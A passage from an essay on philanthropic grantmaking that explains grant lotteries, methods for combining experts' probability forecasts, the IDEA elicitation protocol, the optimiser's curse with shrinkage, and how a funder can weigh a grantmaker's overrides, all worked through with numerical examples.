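The lottery loses little value because the funder is nearly indifferent between these applicants. Suppose there are 20 applicants and money for ten, and the better ten are each worth 5% more than the others. Choosing at random then loses, on average, about 2.4% of the value of funding the better ten. The lottery won't measure how much the funder's favourite grants achieve, but a larger budget would pay for applications near the cut-off, like these.

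The main difficulty is finding enough applicants. The table shows roughly how many a funder would need for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level.

| Outcome | Without a grant | With a grant | Winners needed, and as many losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee hearing | 30% | 60% | 40 |
| Reporting law, original figures | 40% | 60% | 95 |
| Reporting law, smaller gain | 40% | 45% | 1,530 |
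| Inspection treaty | 2% | 4% | 1,140 |

A funder that drew lots among 20 applicants a year would need four years to detect the effect on hearings and nearly ten to detect the larger gain on the law. No funder in this field could get enough applicants to detect the effects in the last two rows, so a lottery can't check the small probabilities on which the case for a treaty depends. Several funders could pool their results, and they would need fewer applicants if they counted legislators' signatures on a bill instead of recording only whether the total passed a fixed threshold.

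A lottery too small to measure a modest gain could still show that experts had predicted too large a gain. Suppose experts predict an average gain of 20 percentage points, and 40 of 95 winners succeed, compared with 38 of 95 losers. The measured gain is 2 points, with a 95% range from about −12 to 16. The funder couldn't tell whether the grants had helped, but it would have good evidence that the experts' prediction was too high.

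Some of the losing applicants will find other donors. The funder should keep them in the comparison, because the baseline probability is meant to account for what other donors would do. But if two applicants are campaigning for the same bill, a win for one may also count as a success for the other, which would hide the grant's effect. The funder should enter such applicants in the draw as one. It should also keep the experts' forecasts private until the outcomes are known, since other donors might otherwise fund the losers whom experts rated highly, which would make the grants look less effective.

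## Combining the answers and choosing grants

Most grants will never go through a lottery, so a funder usually has to choose without knowing which experts are right. It needs to combine a panel's conflicting answers into one estimate for each proposal, allow for the errors in those estimates, and then decide which proposals to fund.

### Each expert's gain first

Suppose three experts assess the reporting law.

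| Expert | Chance without the grant | Chance with the grant | Funding gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Second | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| Third | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Median | 20% | 30% | 5 points |
| Mean | 23.3% | 32.3% | 9 points |

Subtracting the median baseline from the median funded probability gives 10 points, twice the median gain. The 20% baseline comes from the second expert and the 30% funded probability from the first, so the difference partly reflects their different views of the legislature. A funder that uses medians should therefore calculate each expert's gain first and then take the median.

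The order makes no difference with means. Listing the individual gains still helps, because readers can see that 20 of the 27 points being averaged come from the first expert.

### Mean, median or odds

The choice of average matters most when the chances are small. Suppose five experts give the inspection treaty chances of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10% without a grant, and 0.1%, 0.6%, 1.5%, 3% and 16% with a $1 million grant. The funder could combine each set using the mean, the median or the geometric mean of the odds. For the geometric mean, the funder would convert each probability to odds (1% is 1 to 99), multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back to a probability. The funder must do this for each set separately and then subtract, because the experts' individual gains can be zero or negative and so can't be converted to odds.

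| Method | Without the grant | With the grant | Gain | Expected good if the treaty is worth 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.7% | 4.2% | 1.5 points | 0.23 units |
| Median | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.08 units |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.05 units |

The law originally scored 0.20 units, so the treaty scores higher than the law if the funder uses the mean and much lower otherwise. The most optimistic expert's forecast accounts for 79% of the mean gain.

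*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for taking the mean of the experts' probabilities. If two experts say 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If one of the experts is right and the funder has no idea which, 5.5% is the correct answer. A reader objected that nine people might put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million while a tenth person says 1 in 10. The mean is then 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain.

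Another reader replied that the tenth person may know something the others don't. Suppose ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine might calculate a tiny figure from the sequence's length, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The ten numbers could be the same in both stories, so to find out which one applies to the treaty, the funder has to ask the expert who predicted a 6-point gain to explain it.

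Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right formula also depends on how the experts' evidence is related. Averaging is correct if only one of the experts' views applies, and the geometric mean is correct if they are repeating the same evidence. Neither is correct if their evidence is independent. For instance, suppose 10% of similar bills pass, and two experts with independent evidence each give this bill a 25% chance. Each expert's evidence triples the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, so together they raise the odds ninefold to 1:1, a 50% chance. Experts on a grants panel mostly read the same application, so a funder should seldom raise the estimate that much.

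Forecasts of 0 cause problems for any method based on odds. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) follows the convention that a single forecast of 0 makes the combined forecast 0, unless someone else has said 100%. An expert who rounds 0.3% down to 0 would then reduce the treaty's combined forecast to 0. The funder could replace each zero with a small number, but the result would depend on the number chosen. If one expert on a panel of five says 0, replacing it with 0.0001% instead of 0.1% cuts the combined odds to a quarter.

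Tests on real forecasts don't settle which method of combining them is best. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 methods on up to three sets of forecasts about world events and the replication of research findings. Within each set, accuracy scores differed by only 0.01 to 0.04. The mean and the median were often among the worst, and the best method took the mean and pushed it away from 50%, which helps if the mean is usually on the right side of 50%. However, the researchers had tuned this method using outcomes they already knew. Their setting for research findings, about half of which replicated, would turn a 4% chance of a treaty into less than one in a million. For forecasts by AI systems, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that averaging log-odds, which is equivalent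 to taking the geometric mean of the odds, didn't consistently beat the ordinary mean.

None of these tests measured the effect of a grant. The formula calculates an expected value, so the mean gain is the natural input. Comparing it with the median is still useful, because if they differ by a factor of three, as they do for the treaty, one or two people's forecasts are probably determining the result.

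### The IDEA protocol

Experts sometimes disagree only because they have read a question differently, and averaging their answers can't correct that. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) gives them a chance to find such misunderstandings. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop in 2025 where six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy used the protocol. They considered how likely it is that a government-led project will build and acquire AI that makes AI research ten times faster, if such AI is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035.

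1. **Investigate.** Participants read the definitions, practised giving ranges, and privately recorded a forecast, a 90% range and their reasons.
2. **Discuss.** They saw one another's answers under pseudonyms, looked at data on 35 earlier American innovations, and talked through their disagreements with a facilitator.
3. **Estimate.** Each participant gave a final forecast.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers averaged the best estimates, which gave 34%, and the two ends of the ranges, which gave 11% and 61%.

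The range of 11% to 61% shows how far participants thought better information might move the estimate, not how much their own estimates differed. They had to imagine an ideal forecaster with all the available information, and give a range that they were 90% sure would contain that forecaster's answer. The professional forecasters' own estimates averaged 28%, and the policy experts' averaged 40%.

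People's first forecasts in the workshop closely predicted their final ones (R² = 0.9), and their ranges were slightly wider at the end. Eight of the eleven said the historical data had led them to raise their forecasts. In that data, the government had led 23% of past AI developments and 78% of megaprojects. The organisers held the data back until everyone had made a first forecast, so they had a record of what people thought before seeing it. A funder could do the same with base rates.

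The organisers took the mean of the participants' forecasts instead of asking the group to agree on a number. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, which describes a project that used IDEA to judge research findings, explains that combining answers by formula helps to control groupthink. The mean also kept the workshop's forecasts consistent. Participants had divided the total among five forms that a government project could take, and the five averages (14%, 9%, 4%, 4% and 3%) add up to the mean total of 34%. Geometric means of odds need not add up this way.

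A grants panel would need two probabilities for each proposal, one with the extra funding and one without. Doctors face a similar task when they estimate how patients would do with and without a treatment. In *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) recommend asking doctors for the two figures separately, but warn analysts not to treat the answers as independent, because the first may anchor the second. In their experience, 15 minutes is generally enough to discuss two quantities. At that rate, discussing 20 grants would take five hours, so a funder might use the full protocol only for grants whose ranking is in doubt.

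### Ranges instead of single numbers

Once the funder has combined the answers, multiplying its best estimates of the gain and the value would give a single figure that doesn't show how uncertain the result is. Suppose the treaty's funding gain is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 5 points, and its value is equally likely to be 1, 4 or 40 units. The averages are 2 points and 15 units, as in the original example. The table shows the expected good from $1 million for each of the nine combinations.

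| Funding gain | Worth 1 unit | Worth 4 units | Worth 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 5 points | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

If the gain and the value are independent, the nine cases are equally likely and average 0.30 units, still more than the law's 0.20. But the treaty beats the law in only two of the nine cases, and 74% of its expected good comes from the case in the bottom right-hand corner. The funder now knows to investigate whether the treaty could really be worth 40 units.

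The two quantities may also be linked, because governments may accept a weak treaty easily and resist a strong one. If the 5-point gain always goes with the 1-unit treaty, the 1-point gain with the 4-unit treaty and no gain with the 40-unit treaty, the average falls to 0.03 units. If the 5-point gain goes with the 40-unit treaty instead, and no gain with the 1-unit treaty, the average rises to 0.68 units.

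### The highest estimate is probably too high

Even if each estimate is unbiased, the highest of many is likely to be too high, because a proposal is more likely to come top if the experts have overrated it. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimiser's curse. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example, in which three options each have a true value of zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

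The problem shrinks as the real differences between options grow. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, give these figures for three options:

| True gap between one option and the next, in standard deviations of the error | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
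| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the highest estimate needn't be a bad decision, although the funder will expect too much from it. But if some estimates are less reliable than others, picking the top score can predictably select the wrong option, according to research cited in a comment on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions*. Proposals like the treaty, with small probabilities and large values, are the most likely to rank first by mistake.

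The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average for similar proposals, and to shrink unreliable estimates more:

shrunk estimate = average + weight × (estimate − average)

weight = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Suppose $1 million grants of this kind do 0.10 units of good on average, and their true values have a standard deviation of 0.05. The experts' errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 for the law and 0.15 for the treaty.

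| Proposal | Estimate | Weight | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting law | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Inspection treaty | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Inspection treaty, if treaties' true values vary more | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Shrinking the estimates puts the law ahead of the treaty. But the treaty comes first again in the last row, where the true values of treaty grants have an assumed standard deviation of 0.20. They could vary that much if most treaty grants achieve nothing and a few achieve a great deal. The ranking therefore depends on which proposals count as similar, and the funder should decide that before it sees which proposal benefits.

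The average of all the estimates in a grant round is a reasonable starting point, since nobody selected them for being high. The size of the errors is harder to judge. If 12 experts' errors are independent, averaging their answers cuts the standard deviation of the error by 71%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the experts share sources and assumptions, averaging cuts it by only 26%. Shrinking does not correct an error that affects every proposal, such as anchoring that makes all the estimated gains too small.

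### When the numbers should change a decision

On the shrunk estimates, the law leads the treaty by 0.03 units, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 on that difference. The law is therefore about 69% likely to be the better grant. If the funder has no other reason to prefer either, it should choose the law, even on this weak evidence. But if it has already spent months preparing the treaty grant, a gain of 0.03 units may not justify the work of starting again. A lead of 0.12 units with the same uncertainty would make the law about 98% likely to be better, which would justify changing a settled plan.

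When returns diminish, a funder often does not need to know which grant is better. Suppose the first $500,000 given to either campaign does two-thirds of the good that $1 million would do. Splitting $1 million equally then yields 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 units, more than either campaign would achieve with all of it. If every dollar did equal good, the split would yield 0.135 units, less than the 0.15 from funding the law alone. Uncertainty alone therefore does not justify splitting the money if the funder cares only about the expected total, though a split does reduce the risk of achieving nothing.

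The report on the 2025 workshop recommends a portfolio of policies that prepares for both government-led and private AI development. Suppose one project does 3 units of good if the government leads and none otherwise, and another does 2 units only if private companies lead. Under the workshop's forecast of a 34% chance that the government leads, the projects have expected values of 1.02 and 1.32 units. Under the policy experts' forecast of 40%, both have an expected value of 1.2. A third project that does 1.5 units of good in either case is better than both under either forecast, so a funder can choose it without deciding which forecast is right. The report's example of such work is improving the security of AI models.

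Sometimes a small first grant is better than an immediate choice. Suppose the treaty's 0.12 units consist of a 20% chance that inspections are technically workable, in which case $1 million would do 0.60 units of good, and an 80% chance that they aren't, in which case it would do none. A $100,000 study could find out. The funder would then give the remaining $900,000 to the treaty if inspections work and to the law if they don't:

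0.2 × (0.9 × 0.60) + 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.15) = 0.216 units

Giving everything to the law immediately yields 0.15 units, so the study is worthwhile unless waiting destroys more than about 31% of the later grant's value. If the study gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the expected total falls to 0.178 units and the limit on that loss falls to about 16%. Waiting could easily destroy more than that if a bill must pass before the legislature adjourns. The study would also be pointless if the treaty would do less good than the law even when inspections were workable, because no result could change the decision.

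### Letting a grantmaker overrule the numbers

Grantmakers may have good reason to overrule a ranking because they may know things the form didn't cover. For example, they may have learned from a confidential reference that a campaign's director alienates legislators, or they may know that a strong organisation could be about to close. They may also be right to distrust a surprising result. A discussion of *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal's article about the optimiser's curse, quotes a defence of "cluster thinking", which considers several perspectives and limits the weight of each. Under this approach, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than it would if the claimed factor were ten. Cluster thinking also requires stronger evidence for arguments with stranger implications.

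Such a limit would protect the funder from an absurd estimate of the treaty's value. It would also hide a real hundredfold difference, and a funder looking for rare, very valuable grants would do badly if it missed many of them. Shrinking the estimates is better in this respect, because a grant with an extreme estimate can still rank first if the evidence for it is good.

The case against letting grantmakers overrule results is that they make mistakes too, and these may go unnoticed. Open Philanthropy's staff, for instance, were overconfident in their few surest predictions about grants. A grantmaker who can overrule any result may accept the ones they like and find reasons to reject the rest. Their judgement also suffers from the optimiser's curse, since the cases where they feel most strongly will include many where they are most mistaken. If they distrust a high estimate that the funder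 has already shrunk, they may correct for the same error twice.

A funder can keep much of the benefit by asking the grantmaker which term of the formula is wrong. If the director alienates legislators, the funder should lower the probability of success with funding and recalculate the ranking. If the grantmaker has only a general feeling about the proposal, the funder can treat it as one more estimate. Suppose the panel values the law at 0.15 units with a standard error of 0.05, and the grantmaker values it at 0.05 with a standard error of 0.10. If their errors are independent, the panel's estimate should get four times the weight, and the combined estimate is 0.13. The funder should record the original ranking and the grantmaker's reason for every change, and track both the funded and rejected campaigns. After some years, it could compare the grantmaker's forecasts with the panel's on the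 proposals where they disagreed.
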